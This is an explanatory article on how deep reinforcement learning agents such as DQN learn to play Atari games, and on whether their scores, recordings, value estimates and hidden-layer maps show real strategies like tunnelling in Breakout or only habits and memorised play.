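# Strategies learned by Atari-playing neural networks, and quality of play as a test of intelligence

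## How a network learns to play Atari games, and what is in dispute

The Atari 2600 is a home video game console from 1977. Since 2013 its games have been a standard testing ground for deep reinforcement learning, a way of training neural networks by trial and error. The network tries actions, receives a number called a reward when the score changes, and adjusts its weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Researchers call the trained program an agent. Its policy is the rule it has learned for choosing joystick actions based on what is on the screen.

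Such agents outscore people on many Atari games, and in some recordings they appear to follow a plan. In the best-known case, an agent playing Breakout opens a narrow tunnel at one side of a wall of bricks and sends the ball through it. In *From Pixels to Actions*, Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) counted this among the "surprisingly far-sighted strategies" of the network built by their company, DeepMind. Other researchers doubt that the agents they examined have any notion of a tunnel. Here, a strategy means a pattern of play over time that serves a goal and adapts when the situation changes. Adaptation is the hard condition to check, because a fixed routine looks just like a strategy until the situation changes.

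### The games and the software around them

Nearly all of this work uses the software introduced in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012). The software adds an interface for learning programs to an emulator, a program that imitates the old console. The interface delivers the screen, 160 pixels wide and 210 high, sixty times per second of play. It accepts one of 18 actions: nine joystick positions, each with or without the button. The reward is normally the change in score from one frame to the next. Because the console had only 128 bytes of working memory, a modern computer can run its games at up to a hundred times normal speed, which helps when training takes millions of frames.

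Atari games appealed to researchers because there are hundreds of them, they differ a good deal, and people with no stake in the research had designed them to interest human players. But when only the score counts, odd behaviour can score well. In the first trials by Bellemare and colleagues, doing nothing beat every learning method at Tennis, because a player who never serves never loses a point. Five years later, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) found in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that research groups were testing their agents in many different ways, which makes scores from different papers hard to compare.

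In Breakout the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen. A ball bounces off the paddle, the side walls, the ceiling and a wall of bricks, which is six rows deep in the Atari 2600 version. Each brick the ball hits vanishes and scores points, and the higher rows are worth more. The player has five lives and loses one for each missed ball. A tunnel is a gap that runs up through every row of bricks, usually along one edge. Once the ball gets through, it bounces between the ceiling and the top of the bricks, knocking out many of them while the player does nothing.

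Pong is a simple version of table tennis, with two paddles and a ball. The game's program controls the opponent's paddle. Each side scores a point by getting the ball past the other's paddle, and the first to reach 21 wins.

Video Pinball imitates a pinball table. The player has three balls, and flippers at the bottom to knock them back up among bumpers, spinners and targets. Hitting the Atari rollover target four times earns an extra ball. The player can also nudge the table with the joystick to push the ball. Too much nudging causes a tilt, and under Atari's rules the ball then scores nothing more and the player loses any extra balls.

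### How a deep Q-network learns

The standard agent is the deep Q-network, or DQN. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained it on seven games, using the same network design and settings for each. DQN is a value-based agent, which means it estimates a Q-value for every possible action. The Q-value is the total future score the agent can expect if it takes that action now and plays well afterwards, with later points discounted. To discount a reward, the agent multiplies it by a factor γ (gamma), a little below 1, once for every decision that passes before the reward arrives. At γ = 0.99, a common setting, a point a hundred decisions away counts for about 0.37 of a point. At fifteen decisions a second, a hundred decisions take less than seven seconds.

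*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examines DQNs of the larger design that DeepMind published in 2015.

1. The last four frames enter, in shades of grey and at a size of 84 by 84 pixels. A single frame would show where the ball is but not which way it is moving.
2. Three convolutional layers process them. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture and produces a large number wherever the patch underneath matches a filter's pattern. The first layer has 32 filters of 8 by 8 pixels. The next two have 64 smaller filters each and work on the output of the layer before.
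3. A fully connected layer of 512 units combines the results, and a final layer turns them into one Q-value per action. In Breakout there are four actions: left, right, fire and do nothing.
4. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, holds it for four frames, and starts again.

The third step matters for the tunnel. Convolutional layers apply the same filters everywhere, so they respond to a gap in the bricks in much the same way whether it is on the left or the right. But they output 3,136 numbers, 64 for each of 49 positions on the screen, and the fully connected layer has separate weights for each number. The design therefore doesn't ensure that the network treats gaps on the left and right alike, and it would have to learn to do so through training.

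Training starts from random weights, and nobody supplies the correct Q-values. The network's own later estimates stand in for them. After each action, training moves the Q-value of that action towards a target:

target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The formula comes from the Bellman equation, which requires the true value of an action to equal its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action.

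Suppose the network puts the value of "left" at 5.0. The agent moves left, the ball breaks a brick (r = 1), and the best action in the new situation has a Q-value of 4.5. With γ = 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 4.5 = 5.455, so the old estimate was too low by 0.455. Training then changes the weights slightly to reduce the square of this error. If the change closes a tenth of the gap, the new estimate for "left" is 5.0455.

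Over many repetitions, this moves value backwards from a reward to the actions that led to it. Mitchell (2019), in *Rewards for Robots*, illustrates the process with a simulated robot dog that receives 10 points for kicking a ball and nothing for anything else. When it first succeeds, "kick" at zero steps from the ball gets the value 10. In the next round, "forward" at one step away gets the value 8, because it leads to a position worth 10 and the example discounts future value by a fifth per step. After about three hundred rounds, the dog walks to the ball from any starting distance. In Breakout, the burst of points scored above the wall can likewise raise the Q-value of the shot that removes the last brick in a column, then of the shot before it, and so on. A DQN's foresight consists entirely of values learned this way, since it does not play out future moves before choosing one, as a chess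 program does.

The network also gives up little reward by digging, since it scores for every brick it removes from the column. Mnih and colleagues counted every positive reward as 1 when training the original DQN, so the higher point value of the top bricks can't explain why a network trained that way tunnels to them. For such a network, the advantage of a tunnel is that the ball hits many bricks in quick succession with little risk of being missed.

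Two further devices make the training work. The first is the replay memory, which stores up to a million past steps, each as a situation, action, reward and next situation. Training draws small random batches from this store. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, and an agent that learned only from the latest ones could fall into a loop. For example, if it favours moving left, it gathers experience only of the left side. Kumaran and Hassabis report that performance deteriorated severely when DeepMind's researchers switched the replay memory off.

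The second device is random exploration. At the start of training the agent picks all its actions at random, so that it finds some rewards. The share of random actions then falls steadily to 10 per cent. Lapuschkin and colleagues kept that 10 per cent in the finished agent too, and it had more effect than they expected. Without it, a Breakout agent that lost the ball late in the game could get stuck, where a person would have pressed the fire button for a new ball. The network kept choosing "right" when the paddle was already at the edge, so the picture stayed the same and the network made the same choice again.

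### Actor-critic agents

Several of the best-known studies of Atari strategies did not use a DQN, and a finding about one kind of agent may not hold for another. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) introduced A3C, a method for training actor-critic agents. The network has convolutional layers like a DQN's, but two kinds of output. The actor gives each action a probability, and the agent picks its action at random according to those probabilities. The critic gives a single estimate of the future score from the present situation.

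After the agent takes a few actions, training adds the rewards collected to the critic's estimate for the situation the agent has reached, and compares this total with the critic's earlier estimate. If the critic had estimated a future score of 5 and the total is 5.5, the difference of 0.5 makes the actions just taken more probable, whereas a negative difference would make them less probable. Training also moves the critic's estimate towards the total. A3C keeps the experience varied by running many copies of the game in parallel, each at a different point, instead of using a replay memory. Two later methods, A2C and PPO, train the same kind of agent. In A2C the copies update the network together, and PPO limits how far one update can change the policy.

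A DQN ranks actions by the score it forecasts for each. An actor-critic agent chooses actions with one output, the actor, and forecasts the score with another, the critic. A tunnel could therefore raise the critic's estimate while having little effect on where the actor sends the ball, so evidence about the critic is not necessarily evidence about how the agent plays.

### One tunnel, three readings

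Lapuschkin and colleagues worry about trained systems that succeed by using a cue that merely accompanies the right answer. They name such systems after Clever Hans, a horse in an old psychology case that people credited with doing arithmetic when it was picking up the answers from its trainer's reactions. In their plainest example, an image classifier recognised horses largely by a source tag in the corner of many horse photographs. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

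Now take a Breakout agent that digs a tunnel at the left edge in game after game. At least three explanations fit the recording.

The agent may aim at tunnels. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) state this as a testable hypothesis that the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel and therefore moves the paddle to hit the ball towards it. If so, the agent should still send the ball to the tunnel when the tunnel is shifted to the middle of the wall or the whole screen is mirrored. Atrey and colleagues made such changes for an A2C agent and looked at heatmaps, which show how much each part of the screen contributes to the agent's output. The bright patch on the tunnel did not reliably move with it. This counts against that agent having a general notion of tunnels, though the evidence is about the heatmap and not about where the ball went.

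The agent may instead have a habit of sending the ball to the upper left because this has raised its score. If so, it should not aim for a tunnel in an unfamiliar place, and should keep hitting the old spot even when the bricks there are intact. Training could naturally produce this habit, because an agent that always digs on the left meets few half-dug tunnels elsewhere and so has little chance to learn about them.

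Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019) speculated in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* that one of their PPO agents has no high-level concept of digging a tunnel and "simply strikes wherever it has managed to strike already". An agent with this habit would also follow a gap to a new place, so moving the tunnel could not show whether the agent was really aiming at it. Offering a choice between two gaps might show this, because an agent that aims at tunnels should prefer a gap one brick short of the ceiling to a shallow one that the ball has hit more often.

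The third possibility is that the tunnel comes from a memorised series of moves. Breakout is deterministic in this software, so the same actions from the same start always produce the same game, and an agent can profit from repeating moves that happen to open a tunnel. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, drew a similar conclusion about Pong. Their A3C agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95 per cent of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. After studying heatmaps, they concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's predictability with a precise series of actions, not luring the opponent out of position as they had first thought. If the Breakout tunnel has the same explanation, launching the ball later or slightly changing its speed should be enough to stop the agent from opening it, even with every brick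 left in place.

The DQNs that Lapuschkin and colleagues watched digging tunnels are unlikely to have memorised a whole game, since they made one move in ten at random. A short memorised sequence that starts from a familiar screen would still work despite the random moves. The tunnels may also result mostly from the geometry of the bounces. One test would be to compare the trained agent with a simple program that keeps the paddle under the ball but doesn't aim it. If that program opened tunnels about as often, the tunnels would be no evidence of a strategy.

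## What scores and recordings of play show

In 2013, Mnih and colleagues reported that a DQN beat every earlier learning method on six of seven Atari games and a human expert on three. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) extended the test to 49 games and reported that the agent had learned to tunnel through the wall in Breakout. Most later comparisons of Atari agents with people use the human scores from the 2015 paper.

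### The 2015 results

As in 2013, the researchers trained a separate network for each game, using the same design and training settings throughout. They did not program in what the joystick actions did. They chose the settings through informal trials on Breakout and four other games (Pong, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Beam Rider). Machado and colleagues later recommended tuning on one group of games and reporting results on another, since settings can end up fitted to the games used to choose them.

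For comparison, a professional games tester played the same games, with the sound off for person and agent alike. To put different games on one scale, Mnih and colleagues set random play at 0 and the tester at 100 per cent:

human-normalised score = 100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

They counted 75 per cent or more as human level. The DQN reached that line on 29 of the 49 games, and it outscored the best earlier reinforcement learning methods on 43. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, reprint the scores game by game. On 23 of the 29 games the DQN beat the tester outright, and on the other six it fell between 75 and 100 per cent. These are some of the best and worst results, from games cut off after five minutes:

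| Game | Random play | Human tester | DQN | Human-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video Pinball | 16,256.9 | 17,297.6 | 42,684.1 | 2,539% |
| Boxing | 0.1 | 4.3 | 71.8 | 1,708% |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 31.8 | 401.2 | 1,327% |
| Pong | −20.7 | 9.3 | 18.9 | 132% |
| Seaquest | 68.4 | 20,181.8 | 5,286.0 | 26% |
| Private Eye | 24.9 | 69,571.3 | 1,787.6 | 3% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,366.7 | 0 | 0% |

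In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to cross a room full of hazards and fetch a key before scoring any points. Random play scores zero, so an agent that learns by trial and error hardly ever gets a reward to learn from. Mnih and colleagues wrote that games that need longer plans, such as this one, remained a major challenge for all existing agents.

### What the percentage hides

In Breakout the DQN scored 399.5 points more than random play (401.2 − 1.7), and the tester scored 30.1 more (31.8 − 1.7). Dividing the first by the second gives 13.27, or 1,327 per cent. The ratio of their raw scores is similar, at nearly thirteen.

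Video Pinball tops the table at 2,539 per cent, although the DQN's raw score was only about two and a half times the tester's, a much smaller advantage than in Breakout. The percentage is the DQN's lead over random play (26,427.2 points) divided by the tester's (1,040.7 points). The tester's lead was small because a random player already scores over 16,000. If the tester had scored another 1,000 points, an improvement of 6 per cent, the DQN's result would have dropped to 1,295 per cent.

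Later agents scored even higher relative to humans. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (2017) reports that C51, another value-based agent, scored 949,604 points in Video Pinball. It gives a human score of 17,667.9, about 370 points higher than in the 2015 figures. C51's result is 66,148 per cent with the newer human score and would be 89,685 per cent with the older one, so a 2 per cent change in one person's score changes the agent's result by more than 23,000 percentage points.

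The formula can even give the wrong sign. Van Hasselt and colleagues ran a second test, with different starting positions and a 30-minute time limit. In Video Pinball, the human score was 15,641 and random play scored 20,452, which makes the denominator negative. Their agent, Double DQN, a DQN variant that corrects a tendency to overestimate Q-values, scored 148,884. That is seven times the random score, but the formula gives minus 2,670 per cent. The paper reports plus 2,670, which fits only if the minus sign in the denominator is dropped.

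The DQN's mean score over the 49 games was 241 per cent, but Video Pinball, Boxing and Breakout accounted for 114 of those percentage points. The median, 93.5 per cent, is a much better guide to how the agent did on a typical game. Neither figure shows whether the agent earned its points through clever play or by exploiting a quirk. Machado and colleagues point out that in some games an agent can do best by endlessly collecting small rewards and ignoring what a person would take to be the aim of the game. Lapuschkin and colleagues traced much of their own DQN's success in Video Pinball to nudging the table.

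### Memorised games and sticky actions

The games are deterministic in the original research software, so an agent can score well by carrying out a fixed list of actions regardless of what appears on the screen. Machado and colleagues call this an open-loop policy.

In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng (2026) asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to write game-playing programs without neural networks and to keep improving them using logs and replays. One program scored 400 points in Montezuma's Revenge, where the 2015 DQN had scored nothing. The program ran through 86 prepared blocks of moves, almost regardless of what was happening in the game. Judged by score alone, it had made progress on a game famous for needing long plans. Weng treats it as a counterexample, a sign that the method needs better forms of program for such games.

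Researchers have tried several ways to detect memorised play. Mnih and colleagues began each test game with up to 30 idle moves, so that the agent took over at slightly different moments. This is a weak check because it produces only a few dozen similar openings. Van Hasselt and colleagues used a harder test, in which the agent started each game from 100 different positions taken from a human expert's play and only the points it scored from there counted.

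In Breakout, a DQN still averaged 303.9 points from these positions, against 27.9 for the human player, so it can't have relied on one long sequence that begins with the first serve. In Video Pinball, the game with the highest percentage in the 2015 table, a DQN scored 20,228, slightly less than random play. Across the 49 games, the DQN's median fell from 93.5 to 47.5 per cent. Some of that fall may have other causes, since the time limit and the human scores also changed and the DQN figures came from a separate study. But the time limit is unlikely to explain the contrast between the two games, and that contrast suggests that the Breakout agent's skill carried over to unfamiliar positions far better than the Video Pinball agent's.

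Machado and colleagues recommended a different remedy, which they call sticky actions, and built it into a new version of the software. At each step there is a fixed chance, commonly one in four, that the emulator ignores the agent's chosen action and repeats the previous one. If an agent has memorised a list of 20 moves, each different from the one before, the chance that all 20 go through as planned is 0.75 to the power of 20, or about 3 in 1,000. After the first slip, the ball and paddle are in the wrong places for the remaining moves, so the rest of the list is useless.

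Sticky actions lower the score of an agent that responds to the screen much less than that of an agent that replays memorised moves. If the paddle moves a moment late, the responsive agent can see the error in the next frame and correct it. Sticky actions therefore help distinguish these two kinds of agent. They do little to distinguish an agent that aims at tunnels from one that habitually hits the ball towards the upper left, because both react to the screen and can recover from such errors.

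### The tester and the record holders

Whether an agent is superhuman depends on which human it is compared with. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) collected world records for 58 Atari games and converted them to the usual scale, on which Mnih and colleagues' human tester scores 100 per cent. The median record was about 4,400 per cent and the mean about 99,300 per cent. Rainbow, a value-based agent that combines several improvements to DQN, had a median of about 200 per cent and a mean of about 800 per cent. Toromanoff and colleagues describe the usual human reference as a beginner, although the tester was a professional.

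Weng puts the highest possible score in Breakout at 864, for clearing two walls worth 432 points each. The DQN averaged 401, less than the first wall is worth. Its result is 1,327 per cent if the tester's score of 31.8 counts as 100 per cent, but only 46 per cent if 864 does. The best agent in the 2017 score table averaged 766, or 89 per cent of the way from random play to the maximum.

*GDI* (2021) proposes using world records as the 100 per cent mark in every game and capping each result at 200 per cent, so that no single game can dominate the average. This standard is more demanding, but it isn't quite fair either. A world record is the best game anyone has registered, while an agent's score is usually an average over many games. In the 2015 tests, each game also stopped after five minutes. The tester is too weak a standard for claims about the limits of human play. For the more modest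 claim that an agent plays better than a competent person who has not specialised in the game, the tester is adequate in Breakout but nearly useless in Video Pinball.

### From Agent57 to general-purpose models

In 2020 Agent57, a value-based agent from DeepMind, beat the usual human reference on all 57 games in the standard set, including Montezuma's Revenge. It used a controller that adjusted how much the agent explored and how heavily it discounted later rewards during training. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) objects that even agents that beat this reference on every game fall well short of the human records.

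*AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and reply in text, on 20 Atari games they had not been specifically trained to play. The models received written instructions, recent frames and a record of the results of their earlier moves. They could choose up to ten moves at a time, and the game paused while they worked out a reply. Each run lasted 30 seconds of game time. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 did best among these models, but agents each trained on a single game with a variant of PPO, an actor-critic method, came first on 14 of the 16 games for which such agents were available. Fu and colleagues switched sticky actions off, so their results can't show how much the trained agents relied on memorised play.

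In Breakout, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 4.5 points in its 30 seconds of play. This score isn't comparable with the DQN's 401, which came from games of up to five minutes, but the recordings give some idea of what went wrong. In one case, the model described the ball as moving down and to the right when it was moving down and to the left, then moved the paddle five steps to the right. On multiple-choice questions about motion in short sequences of frames, the tested models got between 47 and 74 per cent right. Most of them did better on questions about what a single frame contained.

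Some differences in score had nothing to do with aiming or tracking. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 2.3 points in Breakout when it received a text notice that it had lost a life, and 1.5 when it didn't. Without the notice, the model could fail to serve the next ball and do nothing useful for the rest of the run. Lapuschkin and colleagues saw much the same stall in a DQN without random moves. In both cases, a low score could be mistaken for poor ball control.

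The weakness with motion already looks temporary. The models that Fu and colleagues tested are older than GPT-6 and Gemini 4. To classify those models' mistakes, the researchers used a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had answered 93 per cent of the same motion questions correctly when they checked it first.

A model's score also depends heavily on how it is allowed to play. GPT-5.4 was one of the models that trailed the trained agents in *AtariBench*, but as the model behind Codex in Weng's experiments, it wrote a Breakout program that scored the maximum of 864 in all three games. The finished program finds the ball and paddle, calculates where the ball will come down and moves the paddle there. The first program to reach 864 read the positions from the console's memory. Codex then used what it had worked out with that program to write a version that took the positions from the picture, which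 also scored 864.

The newest models have made their biggest recorded gains on other games. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small turn-based games whose rules and aims the player must discover. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported in March 2026 that every leading model scored below 1 per cent, while people had solved all the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September with the standard supporting software, which lets a model keep notes as it plays. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* gives its score as 99.9 per cent with different software that rival developers could not use. Because the score depends so much on the software, neither number measures the model alone.

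ARC-AGI-3 gives a model at most 100 per cent for each level, even if it beats the human reference, so one easy level can't dominate the total as Video Pinball can on the Atari scale. The human reference is the second-best of ten first-time players. The model's score for a level is the number of actions this person took divided by the number the model took, squared. A model that needs 100 actions where the person needed 10 therefore gets 1 per cent.

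Also in September 2026, an enthusiast had GPT-6 Astra play through Portal, a three-dimensional puzzle game. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* explains that the game paused whenever the model was thinking and that the model received the player's position along with screenshots. Finishing Portal takes a long chain of correct solutions, so the run is good evidence of planning, but because the game paused, it is no evidence about quick reactions. A DQN playing Breakout has excellent timing but no explicit plan.

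A model can also state a sensible plan and fail to carry it out. In *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), GPT-4o played Montezuma's Revenge and correctly named fetching the key as the goal, but consistently failed to fetch it. A person who read only its comments would credit it with a strategy it did not carry out.

### What a recording adds

A recording preserves the order of events, which a final score omits. Mnih and colleagues wrote that in Breakout "the agent learns the optimal strategy", meaning tunnelling. Their evidence was a video of the agent at successive stages of training. The video shows that the tunnel came before the burst of points and that the agent played this way only after long practice, but not how often it tunnelled or whether it chose its shots in order to open the gap.

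Recordings can also expose weaknesses behind a good score. An early version of Weng's Breakout program scored 387, but the replay showed the ball repeating the same path without hitting any more bricks. The program never missed the ball, so the cycle continued. Codex then made the program shift its paddle slightly whenever it had gone a long time without scoring, which broke the cycle and raised the score to 507.

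The version that scored 387 had no tunnel offset, according to Weng's log, yet it came within 14 points of the DQN's average. The conditions differed, since the program read exact positions from memory and the DQN made one random move in twenty. Even so, a player that returns the ball reliably can score about 400 in Breakout without aiming at a tunnel, so the DQN's score does not show that it tunnelled.

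Watching more games would not settle what drives an agent's choices. Greydanus and colleagues trained one agent to rely on hints planted on the screen, and on video it looked just like an agent that had learned without them. The scores and recordings do establish competence under the conditions of the test. The Breakout DQN could keep the ball in play and clear most of a wall far better than the tester, from many starting positions and despite random slips. Nobody had recorded games with the gap somewhere else, so the recordings can't show whether the DQN would still send the ball to it.

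## What value estimates and hidden layers show

A recording of a game shows which moves an agent made, but not how it rated the alternatives. For a value-based agent, researchers can log these ratings, called Q-values, during play. They can also record the activity of the hidden layers between the screen input and the Q-values.

### Value estimates during play

In 2013, Mnih and colleagues plotted a DQN's value estimate over 30 frames of Seaquest, a game in which the player steers a submarine, shoots enemies and rescues divers. The estimate jumped when an enemy appeared at the left of the screen, and peaked when the agent's torpedo was about to hit it. Once the enemy had gone, the estimate fell back to roughly its old level, which makes sense because the estimate covers only future points and the agent had already received those for the enemy.

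The 2015 paper by Mnih and colleagues includes a similar trace for a tunnel in Breakout. The estimate was about 17 while the DQN cleared the lowest bricks, with a small peak for each one. It rose to about 21 just before the ball broke through the wall, and passed 23 once the ball was through. Training counted every brick as 1, so at γ = 0.99, breaking one brick every six decisions indefinitely is worth 1/(1 − 0.99⁶), or about 17. A value of 23 corresponds to one brick every four or five decisions.

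The estimate rose before the burst of points, so the network must have detected something on the screen that tends to precede such bursts. This could be the shape of the gap, the number of missing bricks or the height of the ball. The rise doesn't show that the agent was aiming to make a tunnel. Training passes value back from a reward however the agent reached it, so the estimate would also rise if the tunnel came from habit or memorised moves. Even a network trained only to forecast the score of a simple ball-following program could learn to raise its forecast as the wall lost bricks.

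The Pong trace in the same paper is more informative than the Breakout trace because it gives a value for each action at each moment, not just one for the whole situation. While the ball was on its way to the agent's paddle, all actions had values around 0.7. As the ball came closer, the value of "up" stayed high while the value of "down" fell to −0.9, because moving down would have lost the point. This difference explains why the DQN moved up. The trace doesn't show whether the network based the difference on the ball or on something that moves with it, such as the opponent's paddle.

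Mnih and colleagues also used Q-values to follow progress in training. They collected a fixed set of screens from random play, took the highest Q-value for each screen, and averaged these values across the set. This average rose smoothly while game scores jumped up and down. It is a useful sign that training is stable, but a poor measure of skill, since DQNs tend to overestimate their future score.

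### When the choice of action matters

Lapuschkin and colleagues measured how far apart a DQN's Q-values are at each moment:

Δq = (q_max − q_min) / q_max

Here q_max is the highest Q-value among the available actions and q_min is the lowest. When the ball is high up in Breakout, the four actions might have values of 20.0, 19.9, 19.9 and 19.8, which makes Δq 0.2/20, or 0.01. If the ball is about to pass the paddle on the left, "left" might still be worth 20 while "right" is worth 14, which makes Δq 0.3.

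Δq was calculated over 500 frames of Breakout for a network at three stages of training. After 2 epochs of 100,000 training steps each, Δq fluctuated strongly with no clear pattern. After 20 epochs, it had distinct peaks. After 200 epochs, it was close to zero except when a falling ball was low enough to need a response. The peaks were higher once the ball had sped up, since a faster ball leaves less time to recover from a wrong move.

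Part of the change may come from the formula. Q-values generally grow during training, and a gap of 0.2 between actions gives a Δq of 0.2 when the best action has a value of 1, but only 0.01 when it has a value of 20. But this growth can't explain why the remaining peaks coincide with a falling ball, so the trained network did distinguish the moments when its move mattered. The formula suits Breakout, where players never lose points. In Pong it would give 2.3 for the values of 0.7 and −0.9, and a negative number whenever every action had a negative value.

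Δq is much less useful for telling whether the agent aims at a tunnel. Its peaks mainly reflect the danger of missing the ball, whereas aiming means choosing among paddle positions that would all return the ball, but at different angles. The Q-values for these choices may differ very little. Q-values estimate future reward given good play after the move, so one step the wrong way barely lowers the value if the paddle can still get back in time. But a DQN picks the move with the highest Q-value, however small its lead, so a tiny difference can decide where the ball goes. A more direct test would compare the Q-values of two moves that both return the ball, first with a half-dug tunnel on the screen and then with the gap filled in. If the preference for one move disappeared, the gap must have contributed to it.

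### Maps of hidden activity

The last hidden layer of the 2015 DQN produces 512 numbers for each situation. Researchers often use t-SNE to see which situations the network represents similarly. This method plots each list of numbers as a point on a flat map, keeping similar lists close together where possible. Distances between far-apart groups on the map mean little.

Mnih and colleagues mapped the activity in the DQN's last hidden layer during two hours of Space Invaders. Screens that looked alike were mostly close together on the map, as were some that looked different but had similar values. For example, screens with different protective bunkers were close together near the end of a level, when the bunkers hardly affect the player's future score. When the researchers added half an hour of human play, the points for the two kinds of play overlapped, so the grouping wasn't peculiar to the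 DQN's own games. Some grouping by value is unavoidable, though, because only one layer of weights separates this activity from the Q-values.

In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) extended the method using DQNs for Breakout, Seaquest and Pac-Man. They recorded 120,000 situations and coloured the points on each map by facts about the game, such as the ball's position or whether at least one column of bricks was clear.

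They then reduced the map to a simplified decision process. An algorithm sorted the situations into 15 to 25 groups by their position on the map and their estimated value. It also used the moments just before and after each situation, so a continuous stretch of play tended to stay in one group. Each group became a single state of the simplified process, and each transition between groups became a "skill" with an average duration and reward. The researchers tried many settings and chose the best model on four criteria, including how well it fitted the observed values. None of 10,000 models built from random groups scored better.

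In three of the Breakout groups, the DQN was digging a tunnel on the left. These groups differed in the ball's position and direction. The value estimate rose as fewer bricks remained in the tunnel and was highest when the tunnel opened. Play then passed through one small region of the map into groups in which the ball was above or below the remaining bricks. Zahavy and colleagues concluded that the DQN had learned a two-stage policy of carving a tunnel on the left and then keeping the ball above the wall.

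The map is good evidence that this DQN regularly opened a tunnel on the left. The division into two stages is weaker evidence of a plan, because the rules of the game partly produce it. Bricks don't come back until the screen is cleared, so until then play can go from "no tunnel" to "tunnel" but not back. The two kinds of screen also look different, and passing the same frames through an untrained network would show how much of the grouping comes from appearance alone.

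One group of situations came from an emulator bug that sometimes let the ball through an unfinished tunnel. The DQN gave these situations the same high values as those with a finished tunnel. Zahavy and colleagues took this as a sign that the network had learned how the game behaves and not just what it looks like. It also suggests that a high value did not require a complete gap, and that a ball above the wall may have been enough. Their gradient heatmaps pointed to another cue, the score digits at the top of the screen. The score rises as bricks disappear, so a network could use it to predict that a breakthrough is near without responding to the tunnel.

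Other groups were artefacts of how the software handles the start of a game. There are no earlier frames yet, so it fills their places with blank ones. These opening situations formed their own tight groups, and the network estimated their values incorrectly.

The Pac-Man DQN collected the four bonus pellets in the corners of the maze at very specific times and in a fixed order: bottom left, top right, bottom right, top left. Its hidden activity grouped situations by location and by the pattern of remaining pellets. Both a planned route and a memorised one would look like this. The DQN also gave lower values to screens with a bonus box worth 100 points. Zahavy and colleagues attributed this to training, which capped each reward at 1 and so made the box worth no more than a pellet.

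In Seaquest, shooting an enemy scores points immediately, but rescuing divers scores points only when the submarine surfaces with six on board. The DQN's hidden activity separated situations by oxygen level and by whether it had collected a diver. Its value estimates varied with the oxygen level and the number of enemies, but did not rise when a diver was on board or within reach. It never collected more than two divers. Surfacing without a diver loses a life, and the DQN surfaced for air when it had a diver and stopped just short of the surface when it didn't. Someone who saw only that the hidden activity registered divers might have concluded that the DQN had a strategy for rescuing them, when it had learned a rule for getting air.

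Zahavy and colleagues also tested whether the simplified process could predict failure. They built it from 100 games, noted how play moved between groups in the best and worst of them, and then followed 60 new games, stopping any that began to look more like the worst ones. The games they let finish scored higher than the average of all 60, by 36 per cent in Breakout, 20 per cent in Seaquest and 4.7 per cent in Pac-Man. Movement between the groups therefore helps predict success. But the gain came from leaving out games that were going badly, and they did not change the hidden activity to see whether the DQN would play differently.

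### A network with readable parts

An ordinary DQN is hard to interpret, so *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks* (Annasamy and Sycara, 2018) introduces a value-based agent with parts that a person can inspect. The agent turns the screen into 256 numbers and compares them with 20 stored patterns, called keys, for each action. Each key has a fixed value between −25 and 25. An action's Q-value is the weighted average of its keys' values, with closer matches getting more weight. If an action had only two keys, with values of 25 and −5 and weights of 0.8 and 0.2, its Q-value would be 0.8 × 25 − 0.2 × 5 = 19.

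A second part of the network learns to rebuild the screen from the 256 numbers, so it can turn a key into a picture. In Ms. Pac-Man, the pictures for high-valued keys showed yellow blobs in different places for different actions. Annasamy and Sycara suspected that the blobs were remembered positions of Ms. Pac-Man, each tied to a move. To test this, they chose actions by comparing the current screen directly with the pictures. At best, these matched the agent's choices 31 per cent of the time, against 11 per cent for random guessing among nine actions.

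The pictures explain only a little of what the agent did, and less than that comparison suggests. Three of the nine actions made up nearly 65 per cent of the agent's moves, so always guessing the most common action would be right at least 21 per cent of the time.

Two changes to the games gave better evidence of memorisation. In Ms. Pac-Man, Annasamy and Sycara put an extra pellet right beside a path the agent had followed in training. The agent left it uneaten and continued its trained moves. In Space Invaders, the agent had learned to clear a triangular formation of ships by shooting from the far left. When the researchers turned the formation upside down, the agent still shot from the left and failed to clear the ships.

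Both examples are hand-picked, and the agent trained for only 10 million frames, a twentieth of the usual amount for the agents it was compared with. But it still played Ms. Pac-Man fairly well, averaging 6,132 points during training, while a Double DQN trained for the same number of frames averaged 2,251. The agent could evidently score well in the familiar game and still repeat old moves when the game changed.

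### Probes and interventions

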